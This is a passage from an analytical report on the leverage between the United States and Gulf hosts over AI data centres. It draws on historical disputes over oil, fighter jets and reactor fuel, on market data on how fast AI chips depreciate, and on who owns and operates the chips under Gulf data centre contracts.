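Investment in a Gulf data centre is sunk, as it is in a power plant, and the centre's value depends on changing technology, as a computer factory's does. Kobrin's result suggests that the terms for the chips will shift in the host's favour slowly, if at all. The buildings, electricity and permits look more exposed to pressure from the host. Woodhouse's cases suggest that trouble over these is most likely after a shock, for instance if demand for computing collapsed and a state-backed company had promised to pay for capacity that nobody used.

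None of the samples contains an asset comparable to AI chips. A power plant can run for decades after its builder has left, and a factory's machines usually lose value more slowly than the products they make. The tests also did not cover equipment that needs a new license from the home government for each delivery.

The usual measure of bargaining power, the foreign share of ownership, would also fail here. Kobrin and Vachani treated a fall in that share as a gain for the host. If a Gulf company buys its chips outright, the foreign share is zero from the first day, which would imply that the supplier has no bargaining power left. But in the formal models, a host that has paid for everything can be the weaker party.

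## Historical cases: oil, aircraft and reactor fuel

Three disputes that began in the 1970s show how much a supplier can still withhold once the host controls the asset. Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi took over oil fields that needed little from abroad to keep producing. Iran had American fighter jets that needed a steady supply of spare parts, and India had American reactors that needed imported fuel to run. Iran and India had bought their equipment, as some Gulf companies now buy chips, so they had nothing to seize, and Washington's leverage over them came from later deliveries of parts and fuel.

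### Saudi Arabia buys Aramco

The Arabian American Oil Company (Aramco) ran the main Saudi oil fields for its four American owners, Exxon, Texaco, Mobil and Standard Oil of California (now Chevron). Saudi officials discussed nationalising it in the early 1960s but decided against it, according to Sarbu's *A Comparative Analysis of Oil Production Sectors* (2011). Ahmed Zaki Yamani, the oil minister from 1962, later proposed that the state buy a share instead, which he called participation. The owners resisted until 1972. By then Algeria had taken 51% of the French oil operations in Algeria, and Libya and Iraq had nationalised some foreign holdings outright, so selling a share looked like the milder outcome.

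The Saudi state took over Aramco in steps, which McMurray (2024) sets out in *Energy to the World*, the company's official history. Under an agreement of December 1972, the state acquired 25% on 1 January 1973 and was to reach 51% by 1982. Stevens (2020), in *The Case of the Gulf Cooperation Council*, puts the opening stake at 40%, but Time's *Oil*, a magazine report from the period, also gives 25%, at a price of more than $500 million. The timetable lasted less than a year. In December 1973 Kuwait announced that it would take 60% of its own oil company, and Saudi Arabia went to 60% of Aramco in 1974. In February 1979 Saudi Arabia announced an agreement to buy the rest, which the two sides signed in 1980, with financial effect backdated to 1976.

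The Saudi state gained control of Aramco before it owned most of the company. In October 1973 Arab producers stopped oil shipments to the United States because of its support for Israel. The Saudi state owned only a quarter of Aramco, but the company's American managers carried out the embargo. Frank Jungers, who ran Aramco at the time, later said that they had acted under threat of complete nationalisation. In three months the price of the main Saudi crude rose from $3.01 to $11.65 a barrel. Saudi Arabia could use its oil exports this way partly because its share of the world total had grown from 13% in 1970 to 21% in 1973, and other producers had little spare capacity.

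The oil fields themselves needed little resupply. Aramco's discovery well, Dammam No. 7, had been producing for about 45 years when the company shut it in 1982 for lack of demand, and it could still yield about 1,800 barrels a day under its own pressure. Sarbu cites two estimates of how fast output from Saudi Arabia's existing fields declines, the petroleum ministry's figure of no more than 2% a year and an outside estimate of 6% to 8%. In the simple formula for when a host gains by breaking a deal, with the same 10% discount rate, the threshold is 83% of the income at a 2% decline and 56% at an 8% decline. Both are well above the 22% to 40% for chips.

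Saudi Arabia did need managers and buyers. Saudis made up 82% of Aramco's workforce in 1971 but held only 12% of its management jobs in 1972, and the American owners shipped and sold the oil. The White House's *Panama City Aramco Meeting* (1976), a background note on the talks over full ownership, lists access to oil and fees for services among the subjects and predicts that the companies would keep helping with exploration, marketing and technical work. IGF's *Saudi Arabia*, a 2018 case study from an intergovernmental forum on mining, argues that the gradual purchase kept American management in place and that a more aggressive takeover would have been worse for the kingdom. Such a takeover would probably have put the fields under Petromin, a state company with a long record of delayed and unprofitable projects.

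Saudi Arabia gradually needed the former owners less. Saudis held 46% of the company's supervisory jobs in 1976 and nearly 62% in 1984, when it got its first Saudi president. A new centre in Dhahran took over exploration and engineering work that the owners had done in the United States and Europe. Stevens adds that the big oil companies had handed much of their technical work to service companies, which a state could hire directly.

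The former owners still had some leverage as customers. The Christian Science Monitor's *Saudis may sell oil to companies beside Aramco* (1982) reports that the four companies thought the Saudi price of $34 a barrel was too high and had let the kingdom's output drop to its lowest level in a decade. The government responded by considering other buyers.

The kingdom also did not depend on the companies for new money. Aramco's output more than doubled between 1970 and 1974, which does not fit Stevens's claim that oil companies in the Gulf effectively stopped investing at this time for fear of nationalisation. The government then used its oil revenue to pay for a gas-processing network, which Aramco estimated at $12 billion to $14 billion. Chile had eased its terms in 1955 to attract new investment in copper, but Saudi Arabia could finance its own expansion and hire the skills it lacked.

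### Abu Dhabi keeps its partners

Abu Dhabi began the same way. Its national oil company, ADNOC, took 25% of the main onshore and offshore ventures in 1973 and 60% in 1974, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Abu Dhabi (U. A. E.)*. ADNOC stopped there, and foreign companies kept the remaining 40%.

Stevens explains that Abu Dhabi and Qatar did not follow Kuwait towards full ownership because their governments felt they lacked the technical and managerial capacity to run the industry alone. The companies had contributed to this lack of capacity by being reluctant to share what they knew, fearing that a government that could do without them would take over.

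Abu Dhabi's oil was also harder to extract. Sarbu cites a 2005 comparison in which finding and producing a barrel cost $4.80 in the UAE and $3 in Saudi Arabia. But Sarbu considers both national companies to have been technically capable by then, and argues that how each state organised its oil institutions may matter more than geology.

Abu Dhabi kept its partners but still pressed them. When BP wanted to sell part of its offshore interest to a Japanese group in December 1972, the government withheld approval until BP agreed to finance a refinery that ADNOC would own, according to the company history *Abu Dhabi National Oil Company*. The onshore partners' earnings were also modest, at about $1 a barrel by most analysts' estimates, according to S&P Global (2017). A 40% stake was therefore a poor measure of how well the companies had bargained.

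The partners could still withhold their best technology. S&P Global links their reluctance to share it at that price, with Gulf state companies or with one another, to repeated delays in Abu Dhabi's plan to raise onshore production to 3.5 million barrels a day. Oil & Gas Journal's *Old onshore concession ends in Abu Dhabi* (2014) reports that ADNOC became the sole shareholder when the 75-year onshore concession expired in January 2014. ADNOC was already considering bids from new foreign partners. Forty years after taking a majority stake, Abu Dhabi could replace any one company but still wanted foreign technology.

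A chip supplier could respond to creeping expropriation in the same way, by sending its newest chips to other customers first instead of stopping deliveries.

### Iran's F-14s after 1979

In 1974 Iran ordered 80 F-14 Tomcats, then among the most advanced fighters in the world, in a deal that Task & Purpose puts at roughly $2 billion. The manufacturer, Grumman, had delivered 79 when the revolution of 1979 overthrew the Shah. The new government cancelled further arms contracts, the United States imposed an embargo, and Iran lost its source of parts and the manufacturer's support. Twenty-seven F-14 pilots left the country in 1979, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Persian Cats*, and the new rulers imprisoned, executed or forced out many other officers.

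The cut-off did not ground the fleet. By September 1980, when Iraq invaded, the air force was returning more of its aircraft to service, according to *A Brief Overview of the F-14A Tomcat in Iranian Service*. The F-14s fought throughout the eight-year war that followed. They shot down an estimated 120 to 150 aircraft, according to National Security Journal's *How the F-14 Tomcat Fighter Went to War Without Spare Parts*. Their powerful radar gave early warning of Iraqi raids. In February 1985, six years after the revolution, 25 of them reportedly flew over Tehran together.

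Mechanics kept these aircraft going by stripping parts from others, improvising repairs and finding suppliers abroad. Washington itself broke the embargo in the mid-1980s, when it secretly sold Iran arms in return for help in freeing American hostages in Lebanon. After the US Navy had retired its own F-14s, the Pentagon decided to destroy the leftover parts to keep them from Iran, but in 2007 the authorities arrested a Long Island man over F-14 parts exported to Malaysia and destined for Tehran.

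More than forty years after the revolution, Iran still had about 40 of the aircraft, of which about 20 were fully ready for combat, according to The National Interest's *What Do Iran and Top Gun Have in Common?* A drop from 79 to 20 over forty years averages about 3.4% a year, close to the rate assumed for a mine in the simple formula. This probably overstates the embargo's effect, because it includes crashes and combat losses, and no air force has every aircraft ready at once. The decline was also uneven, with a sharp drop after the revolution and then a partial recovery. 19FortyFive reports that air strikes have now very likely eliminated what remained of the fleet.

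Denying parts therefore wore the fleet down slowly and incompletely, and the jets remained useful for decades. The cutoff still hurt Iran considerably. Iran had received only 284 of the 714 long-range Phoenix missiles it had ordered, and as late as 2010 it asked for the 80th F-14, which the United States had kept.

A data centre should be at least as easy to keep running as a squadron of F-14s. It contains thousands of nearly identical accelerators, so technicians can take parts from failed machines to repair others. A host that lost its supplier would probably still have most of its chips working a few years later.

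### Fuel for Tarapur

Under a 1963 agreement, the American company General Electric built two reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay, and the United States was to supply their enriched uranium until 1993. The plant opened in 1969. Business India (1993) gives the capacity of each reactor as 210 megawatts. The reactors could not run without fuel, so Washington's position looked much stronger than it would be over Iran's jets.

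After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the United States created the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries agree on common restrictions. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2011) describes how Washington halted nuclear exports to India a few years later and urged other governments to do the same. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 provided the legal basis. It made exports depend on broader safeguards, meaning international inspections of a country's nuclear activities, which India refused. India's Tarapur nuclear power plant also had trouble getting spare parts.

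At first Washington delayed India's fuel requests but did not refuse them. India asked for 19.8 tonnes in September 1978 and a similar amount a year later, and was still waiting for approval in early 1980. That May the US government decided to license both shipments, although India had not accepted the new safeguards. The United States could have kept up the pressure, but a State Department official explained in the Christian Science Monitor's *India pleased with plans by US to sell it uranium* (1980) that Washington wanted closer ties with India because of the conflicts in Afghanistan and Iran.

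The dispute continued after the approval. In July 1982 the United States proposed that France take over as the supplier, as India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told the upper house of parliament (Rajya Sabha, 1982). French fuel arrived in May 1983. Once India had another supplier, Washington lost its leverage over the plant, because it could no longer threaten to shut the reactors by withholding uranium.

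Washington itself had suggested the French replacement, however, so France was not breaking an American embargo. The United States presumably preferred an ally's fuel to a complete breakdown of the 1963 agreement. One reason to fear a breakdown was the spent fuel at Tarapur, from which India could extract plutonium. *Tarapur* (1984), from the Wisconsin Project, an American group that opposes the spread of nuclear weapons, reports India's claim that it could use that plutonium for any purpose, including weapons, once the agreed supply ended in 1993. The group rejected the claim.

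The same problem could arise with chips. If the United States let a Gulf company buy accelerators on condition that it kept out certain Chinese customers, the company would have less reason to comply once deliveries had stopped for good, and its installed chips might run for years.

In 1993 France also decided to stop supplying India with uranium when its arrangement ended that October. Some Indian officials suspected a ploy to make India sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993). The wider restrictions lasted until 2008, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that India had built up its nuclear industry with little outside help before then. An Indian envoy said in 2008 that a significant expansion would require importing larger reactors and more uranium.

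The group's refusal thus held India back for much longer than an American refusal alone could have. But India did not make the concession that Washington had sought. It tested nuclear weapons again in 1998 and stayed outside the treaty, and from 2005 President George W. Bush worked to restore full civil nuclear cooperation anyway.

### Where AI chips fit

| | Gulf oil fields | Iran's F-14s | Tarapur reactors | AI chips in the Gulf |
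|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life of the asset | Decades | Over 40 years, in shrinking numbers | Decades, if fuelled | Several years of operation, but fewer near the frontier |
| Need for resupply | Low: mainly skills and buyers | High: parts and missiles | Total: no fuel, no power | Low to keep running, high to keep up |
| Other suppliers | Service companies and other buyers | Smugglers, middlemen and Iran's own workshops | France, with American agreement | Few at the frontier |
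| Outcome | Hosts took control; Abu Dhabi kept partners for their technology | About a quarter of the fleet ready for combat after 40 years | The plant got its fuel, and Washington lost its hold over it | Undecided |

Like the F-14s, chips keep working after deliveries stop. Their owner still depends on resupply because newer chips make the old ones less valuable. The useful measure is frontier-relative value, meaning what a stock of chips is worth compared with the newest and largest stocks elsewhere. An embargo can destroy most of that value even if every chip still works.

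None of the historical assets became outdated to the same degree as AI chips. Oil from a well drilled in 1938 sells for the same price as similar oil from a new one. Tarapur's electricity was as useful to the grid as electricity from a more modern plant. Fighter jets do become outdated, but in the 1980s the F-14s were fighting MiG-23s and Mirage F1s, aircraft of roughly their own generation.

Suppose a dollar spent on new chips buys twice as much computing every two years, and the price of computing falls to match. Chips that never broke down would earn half as much after two years and a quarter as much after four, whereas Iran's fleet took about forty years to shrink to a quarter. If computing were scarce, its price would fall more slowly and old chips would keep more of their value. They would also remain useful for work that doesn't need the newest models, as the F-14s did for air defence.

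Because chips improve quickly, delaying supply would give more leverage than it did at Tarapur. India waited more than a year and a half for an answer on its first fuel request, but the uranium would have been just as useful when it arrived. Under the same assumptions, a Gulf company that waited two years for chips would receive machines worth half as much as when it ordered them, unless the supplier replaced them with newer ones. Washington could cause that loss by processing licence applications slowly, without announcing an embargo or committing a clear breach that the host could protest.

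Chips may also be harder to replace than reactor fuel. Uranium enriched to the right level in France could replace American uranium at Tarapur, but a different brand of chip may require new software and may be a generation behind. A substitute that looked adequate at the cut-off could fall further behind each year. If its maker were improving faster than the American companies, the gap would close and the host's position would strengthen with each new model.

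The oil cases also overstate the Gulf hosts' leverage over AI chips. In 1973 Saudi Arabia supplied a fifth of the world's oil exports, and its customers had few other places to buy. A company that rents computing in the Gulf can move much of its work to a data centre in another country if there is room for it. Seizing the Gulf data centre would not stop such customers from leaving.

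## Market data: how fast AI chips lose value

The simple formula for when a host gains by breaking a deal used two assumed rates of decay for the income from AI chips, 15% and 35% a year. Market data can test these rates, but people use five different measures of how long a chip lasts. Physical failure is when the chip stops working. Accounting life is the number of years over which the company that owns the chip spreads its cost in its books. The resale price is what a buyer would pay to own the chip, and the rental price is what a customer pays to use it for an hour. The fifth measure is frontier-relative value.

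A chip can work perfectly and be in use all day even after it has been fully written off in the accounts and has lost nearly all its resale value. Only resale and rental prices show economic depreciation, the yearly fall in what an asset can earn or be sold for. The rental price is closer to what a host would keep if it broke a deal, because the host would go on running the chips rather than sell them.

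### Working life and accounting life

AI chips can run for much longer than the two or three years that some investors assume. The French supercomputing centre Jean Zay keeps its chips in use 85% to 94% of the time for five to six years, then moves them to lighter work for several more. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) therefore assumes a total life of ten years. That is still a forecast for the centre's H100s, which it installed in 2024. A Google Cloud executive interviewed in a16z's *Surviving the AI Sprint* said that the company's own AI chips were at 100% utilisation after seven or eight years.

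Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) bought used V100s, an Nvidia chip from 2018, built a cluster of 128 from second-hand parts and ran it for a year. They stress-tested the chips first, removed the unsuitable ones and kept 10% extra as spares. Their experience suggests that a host without a supplier would need only a small share of its chips as spares, but it doesn't give a failure rate because the sample leaves out every chip that broke before reaching the market.

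Accounting lives are less useful as evidence, because companies choose them. A company that spreads the cost of a $30,000 chip evenly over six years records an expense of $5,000 a year. If it chose three years instead, it would record $10,000 a year. The longer schedule therefore raises reported profit in the first three years without bringing in any more cash.

Amazon raised its estimate of its servers' useful life from three years to four in 2020, and by 2023 Amazon, Microsoft and Google were all using six, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, also uses six years, while its competitors Lambda and Nebius use five and four. Meta uses 5.5 years, according to coai's newsletter *burry was right about the chips*. Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* suggests that Amazon has since shortened its estimate.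 The three largest companies adopted six years before they bought most of their AI chips, so the six-year figure mainly reflects their experience with ordinary servers.

Accounts can badly overstate the value of equipment that improves quickly. DSHR's Blog (2025) gives the example of specialised Bitcoin-mining computers. One estimate put their economic life at 16 months because more efficient models kept arriving, but mining companies wrote them off evenly over five years. At the end of its economic life, a machine would still have been on the books at 73% of its cost.

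### Resale prices

Cao and colleagues also collected second-hand prices from eBay. The V100 cost $10,000 at its launch in May 2018 and $60 in March 2026, a fall of 99.4%. Its successor, the A100, cost $12,000 in May 2020 and $1,900 in March 2026, a fall of 84.2%. On average, the V100 lost about 48% of its value a year and the A100 about 27%.

The losses were not even. Cao and colleagues fitted a curve to each chip's prices,

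P(t) = P₀ × e^(−(t/τ)^β),

where P₀ is the launch price, t is the chip's age in months, and τ and β set how quickly and in what pattern the price falls. If β were 1, the chip would lose the same percentage every year. They found 2.43 for the V100 and 4.66 for the A100, which means that the percentage loss grows as the chip ages. On this curve, an A100 had lost about a quarter of its value after four years and nearly 60% after five.

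The curve is based on very few prices, and none from a chip's first three years, when the big data centres were not yet selling. It implies that a V100 cost about $700 in May 2024, but the team paid $215 that month. They were buying in bulk, which may explain part of the difference.

The H100 has held its value better so far. Cao and colleagues give a second-hand price of $18,500 in March 2026, about 42% below its 2024 list price of roughly $32,000. By then the chip had been on the market for three and a half years, so if it follows the pattern of the older chips, its steepest losses may still be ahead.

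### Rental prices

The chip research firm SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 cloud companies and customers each month about what they pay. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The price history published with its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* goes back to 2023 and gives the range covering the middle half of contracts. SemiAnalysis sells this kind of data and helps arrange rentals, so it has a commercial interest in a busy market, but other firms' figures for later in the year are also high.

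Renting an H100 cost $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up 22% in a month, according to data from Ornn, a trading platform for computing time, cited in the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). In mid-October, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

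| Date | What the price covers | H100, dollars per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | One-year contracts | 2.70–3.40 | SemiAnalysis |
| Last quarter of 2024 | One-year contracts | 1.90–2.10 | SemiAnalysis |
| October 2025 | One-year contracts | 1.45–1.95 | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | One-year contracts | 2.00–2.70 | SemiAnalysis |
| April 2026 | One-year contracts | 2.10–2.70 | SemiAnalysis |
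| 7 September 2026 | Hourly cloud rental | 3.28 | 정 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Transactions at specialist AI clouds | 2.74 | EconoTimes |
| Mid-October 2026 | Advertised prices | 3.53 | EconoTimes |

The last three rows do not continue the one-year series. Customers usually pay more per hour for short rentals, and Ornn's price had swung between the mid-$2 range and more than $3 within 30 days. The rise after April is therefore less certain than the rise before it.

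The newest figures are mixed. According to TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, the data firm Silicon Data found that short-term rents for the B200, a newer Nvidia chip, were 28% higher in November than in May, and prices for 12-month contracts had risen 22%. But The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in the last weeks of November. In December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said AI start-ups were quietly looking for someone to take over their servers. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, reports that SpaceX cut its rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, from $15.50 to about $11. If $11 is an hourly price per chip, it is still well above the $6.75 Ornn recorded for a B200 in September.

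Prices for one-year contracts give a rough rate of decay. The middle of the price range fell by about 21% a year from early 2023 to October 2025, which is within the assumed 15% to 35%. From early 2023 to April 2026, the average fall was only 8% a year, because half a year of rising prices made up for much of the earlier decline. According to the threshold formula, a host gains by breaking the deal if it receives less than 32% of the income at the 21% rate, or less than 56% at the 8% rate.

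Both rates are probably too low for the formula, which uses income after costs. If an H100 costs 50 cents an hour to run, income after costs fell by about 26% a year up to October 2025, and by 9% a year up to April 2026.

An H100 rented out all year at $2.35 an hour would bring in about $20,600, more than its second-hand price of $18,500. This is partly because the rent also covers the server, network, building, electricity and staff, which someone who buys a used chip on its own still needs. A host that took over a working data centre would already have them, so resale prices understate what it would gain from a seizure.

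### Two to three years or five to six?

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, argues that AI chips become obsolete in two or three years. He accuses the large cloud companies of inflating their profits by writing the chips off over five or six years. According to coai, he estimates that this will understate depreciation by $176 billion through 2028.

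Nvidia responds that older chips find new buyers. Mihir Kshirsagar examines this defence in *AI Chip Lifespans*, a note from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He accepts that a chip could in principle move from training new models to inference (running finished models for users) and then to general scientific computing. If there were enough buyers at each stage, a depreciation schedule of five or six years might be right even though a chip is competitive at the frontier for only one or two.

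Kshirsagar doubts that buyers for used AI chips exist. Nvidia's data centre business takes in more than $115 billion a year, and the market for used chips is a fraction of that size. Buyers also need power, cooling and expertise, so most of the companies able to use second-hand chips are themselves trying to sell them. Each new generation of chips also lowers the price of the previous one. Kshirsagar compares this with Tesla, whose price cuts on new cars reduced the value of used ones by 25% to 30% a year.

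SiliconANGLE, which is sponsored by many of the companies it covers, argues instead that a chip can be useful for six years. It would spend the first two training large models, the next two answering users' requests in real time, and the last two on work that can wait, such as processing documents overnight. SiliconANGLE still expects the big cloud companies to shorten their depreciation schedules to five years as new generations arrive every 12 to 18 months. An executive at a specialist AI cloud, quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve*, says that chips his company has fully written off are still in its fleet.

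Much of this disagreement is about wording, since a chip can stop being competitive for training after two years and still earn money for six. The remaining dispute is over how much it earns in the later years. Kshirsagar's strongest evidence on this was rental prices in December 2025, when H100s rented for about $2.10 an hour and A100s for $1.35. He took these prices to be running costs plus a small margin.

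That seems too pessimistic. Dividing the yearly electricity consumption that Léobet and colleagues report for Jean Zay's H100s by the hours worked gives about 0.9 kilowatt-hours per chip for each hour of work, including storage and cooling. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 9 cents. Staff, repairs and the building cost more, but they would have to cost around twenty times as much as the electricity to use up an hourly rent of $2.10.

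Kshirsagar has a better argument about scarce power. If a data centre cannot get more electricity, each old chip takes up power that a new one could use to earn several times as much. The owner should then scrap the old chip even though it still makes money. But this applies only if the owner can buy the new chip. A Gulf host that had lost its supplier would have no better use for the power inside the data centre, so it would keep its old chips running for longer than an American cloud company would. Cheap electricity would help too, because Cao and colleagues find that old chips use so much more energy for the same work that they are economical only where power is inexpensive.

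### What the 2026 shortage changed

H100 rents rose in early 2026, although most people in the market had expected them to fall as the more efficient Blackwell chips arrived. Demand had jumped, largely because of AI agents that work through long tasks and use far more computing than a chatbot does. Memory chips became much more expensive, server makers raised their prices, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new data centres. By March, SemiAnalysis could hardly find an H100 to rent on a contract of any length. Some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier, and some new contracts run to 2028, six years after the chip came out.

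Customers' commitments to rent chips until 2028 are evidence against the claim that chips are finished after two or three years. Customers would not make them if they expected the chips to be worthless by then. The commitments also support SemiAnalysis's point that higher rents lengthen a chip's useful life, since the owner can cover the running costs for longer.

But a shortage raises the value of old chips whatever their underlying rate of decline. Kshirsagar's argument was about what happens when new chips flood the market, which did not happen in early 2026. SemiAnalysis itself said that the outcome would depend partly on how much capacity the new GB300 data centres added during the year. The unsold servers of late November may be the start of a glut that would test Kshirsagar's argument. Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) had already found, in *Artificial Intelligence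 and the US Economy*, that AI data centres pay for themselves quickly at current prices, but that the need to reinvest so often could become a problem if demand weakened.

The shortage made a Gulf host's installed chips more valuable, but it also made losing the next delivery more harmful. Between May and November, B200 rents rose considerably more than H100 and A100 rents. A host that broke its deal in the middle of the year would have kept the chips whose rents were rising less.

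### How a share of world computing shrinks

A stock of chips can become less important even if its income holds up. US licences for Gulf companies cover 35,000 GB300s. SemiAnalysis equates 24,000 of these chips with 50 megawatts of data centre capacity, so 35,000 would need about 73 megawatts. AI companies routinely sign single contracts for 50 or 100 megawatts, and sometimes more. On the day it opened, a Gulf site with all 35,000 chips would be about as large as one ordinary contract for a leading AI company.

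The faster everyone else adds computing power, the faster a fixed stock of chips shrinks as a share of the world's total. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) measured Nvidia's chips from the mid-2000s to 2025 and found that performance on 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for AI work, doubled every 1.43 years, or rose by about 62% a year. If the world kept the same number of chips and only their performance improved at this rate, total computing power would grow by 62% a year. Companies are also adding chips, so the table includes two faster growth rates, which are assumptions.

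| Years without a delivery | World total grows 62% a year | World total doubles each year | World total triples each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% of the original share | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 38% | 25% | 11% |
| 3 | 23% | 13% | 4% |
| 4 | 14% | 6% | 1% |

If the 35,000 chips started with 0.5% of the world's computing power and the total doubled each year, they would have about 0.03% after four years, even if none failed. Rents have fallen much more slowly than this share would. Renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost about a fifth less in April 2026 than in early 2023, even though the world had added large numbers of better chips in between.

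The host would also need larger deliveries each year just to keep its share of the world's computing power. If the world total doubles every year and each year's chips are 62% faster than the previous year's, the host would have to add about 22,000 new chips in the first year, 27,000 in the second and 33,000 in the third. A single large shipment would therefore raise its share only temporarily.

### What old chips are still good for

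Training a leading model is a race, so a developer's computing power matters relative to its competitors'. Most other uses need only enough computing for the job. A police force that can search its camera footage for a face with today's chips will still be able to do so with those chips in four years, however fast newer ones become. The same is true of translating documents, running a government chatbot or screening intercepted messages.

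Cao and colleagues show that old chips can still run large language models. They split a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) across dozens of V100s, so that each chip handled about one layer and passed its result to the next. At March 2026 prices, the V100s produced about three times as much text per dollar of hardware as new B200s. But by the same figures, a system of eight B200s works more than twenty times as fast as the whole cluster of 128 V100s. The team also had to write its own software to get this performance, which a host without its supplier's engineers might find difficult.

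Old chips lag less at running models than at training them. Running a model often depends on how fast a chip reads from memory, and Del Sozzo and colleagues find that this speed doubles only about every 3.3 to 3.4 years. A four-year-old chip would have about 44% of a new chip's memory speed, but 14% of its speed at 16-bit arithmetic. Old chips can also still handle modest training. Training Lucie 7B, an open French language model with 7 billion parameters, took about 5% of the yearly capacity of Jean Zay's 1,456 H100s.

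Cutting off chip deliveries would therefore do little harm for some years to a host that mainly wanted to use its chips for surveillance or public services, or to rent them to ordinary customers. It would hurt much sooner if the host wanted to train leading models or attract the companies that do. Those companies mostly rent large clusters for four or five years, according to SemiAnalysis. A host whose deliveries had stopped might keep collecting rent until the contract ended, but it could not supply the customer's next cluster.

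## Contracts: who owns, runs and pays for the chips

When an AI chip loses half its value, whoever bought it bears the loss. Vernon assumed that a foreign company bought the equipment, built the site and ran it. That is true of some data centres in the Gulf. At others, a state-backed company has paid for the halls and probably the chips, and American companies operate or rent them. Few of the contracts are public, and the announcements usually name the operator but are vague about who owns the chips.

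### Amazon and Microsoft

Amazon comes closest to Vernon's foreign investor. It already had data centres in Bahrain when it opened more in the UAE in 2022. It owns the servers in both countries and rents computing to customers by the hour, so it would be the first to be affected if either government raised its electricity tariff or tightened its data rules. Amazon built these sites mainly for ordinary cloud services, such as storing company records, so they contain less of the fast-ageing equipment than the newer projects will. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two of its data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and its services were still disrupted in September, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

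Microsoft also runs its own cloud in the UAE, but it is more closely tied to the host. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* describes Microsoft as G42's biggest customer and a $1.5 billion investor in the company. G42's subsidiary Khazna owns large data centre campuses in Abu Dhabi and Dubai and leases space in them, so Microsoft probably keeps some of its chips in G42's halls. In a dispute, Microsoft could lose access to its chips and G42 could lose its main tenant. If G42 raised the rent, Microsoft's shares would slightly offset the increase by giving it a small part of G42's gain.

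### Stargate UAE

The largest project is a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 builds the campus and operates it with American companies, and the computing is reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. The campus is to run on nuclear, solar and gas power.

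Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt. According to SoftBank's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), a joint announcement by the partners, G42 will build it, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. Nvidia supplies GB300 chips, and Cisco supplies networking and security. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* reports that G42 said it would pay to construct the buildings.

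Ownership of the chips is less certain. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in Epoch AI's data centre directory, lists G42 as the likely owner and OpenAI as the user. If so, the host has paid for nearly everything, and the American companies have little of their own money sunk in the site. But Epoch AI notes that reported export agreements would let G42, Oracle or both buy 100,000 advanced chips a year. If Oracle bought them, Vernon's assumption would hold for the most expensive part of the site.

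Later halls may well contain American-owned chips. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that G42 would keep only 20% of the chips in the wider deal with the UAE, with the rest going to American companies. The 35,000 GB300s that Washington licensed for G42 in November 2025 would fill only a little over a third of the first 200 megawatts, so either G42 needs further approvals or another company has to bring the rest.

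The lease matters as much as ownership because it determines who bears the loss when computing gets cheaper. OpenAI does if it has promised to pay for the capacity for years, used or not, but the owner of the chips does if OpenAI pays only for what it uses. The partners' announcements do not include this term. Similar promises to pay regardless of use were a reason many power plant contracts of the 1990s were reopened.

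The partners expected the first 200 megawatts to open in 2026. Epoch AI projected that two buildings would be operating by December, but in mid-November it still listed current capacity as zero. Its newest satellite image was a year old, so that figure is not good evidence that nothing was running. Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt in January 2028.

Epoch AI's projection also shows how much the host depends on later deliveries. The first 200 megawatts would provide computing equal to 253,000 H100s, and the full gigawatt would provide about 2 million. Newer chips would give the later halls about 75% more computing per megawatt. If deliveries stopped after the first phase, the host would have a fifth of the planned power in use but only an eighth of the planned computing.

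Money also flows from the UAE to the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the deal as two investments, the cluster in Abu Dhabi and Emirati funding for Stargate data centres in America. The second gives Washington assets it could freeze in a serious dispute without interfering with the chips in the Gulf.

### Core42 and Humain

At some sites the host both owns and runs the chips. Core42 operates G42's own accelerators in Khazna's halls and rents them to customers. According to SemiAnalysis, Core42 also operates chips in the United States and Africa, where the Emirati government could not protect them from a local order to shut down. For the chips in the UAE, foreign companies risk losing only future sales.

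Humain plans to do the same on a larger scale. In May 2025 NVIDIA announced that Humain was investing in up to 500 megawatts of data centres over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s. Humain's money comes largely from the Saudi state. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), a company blog post, says the state-controlled oil company Aramco holds 49% of Humain.

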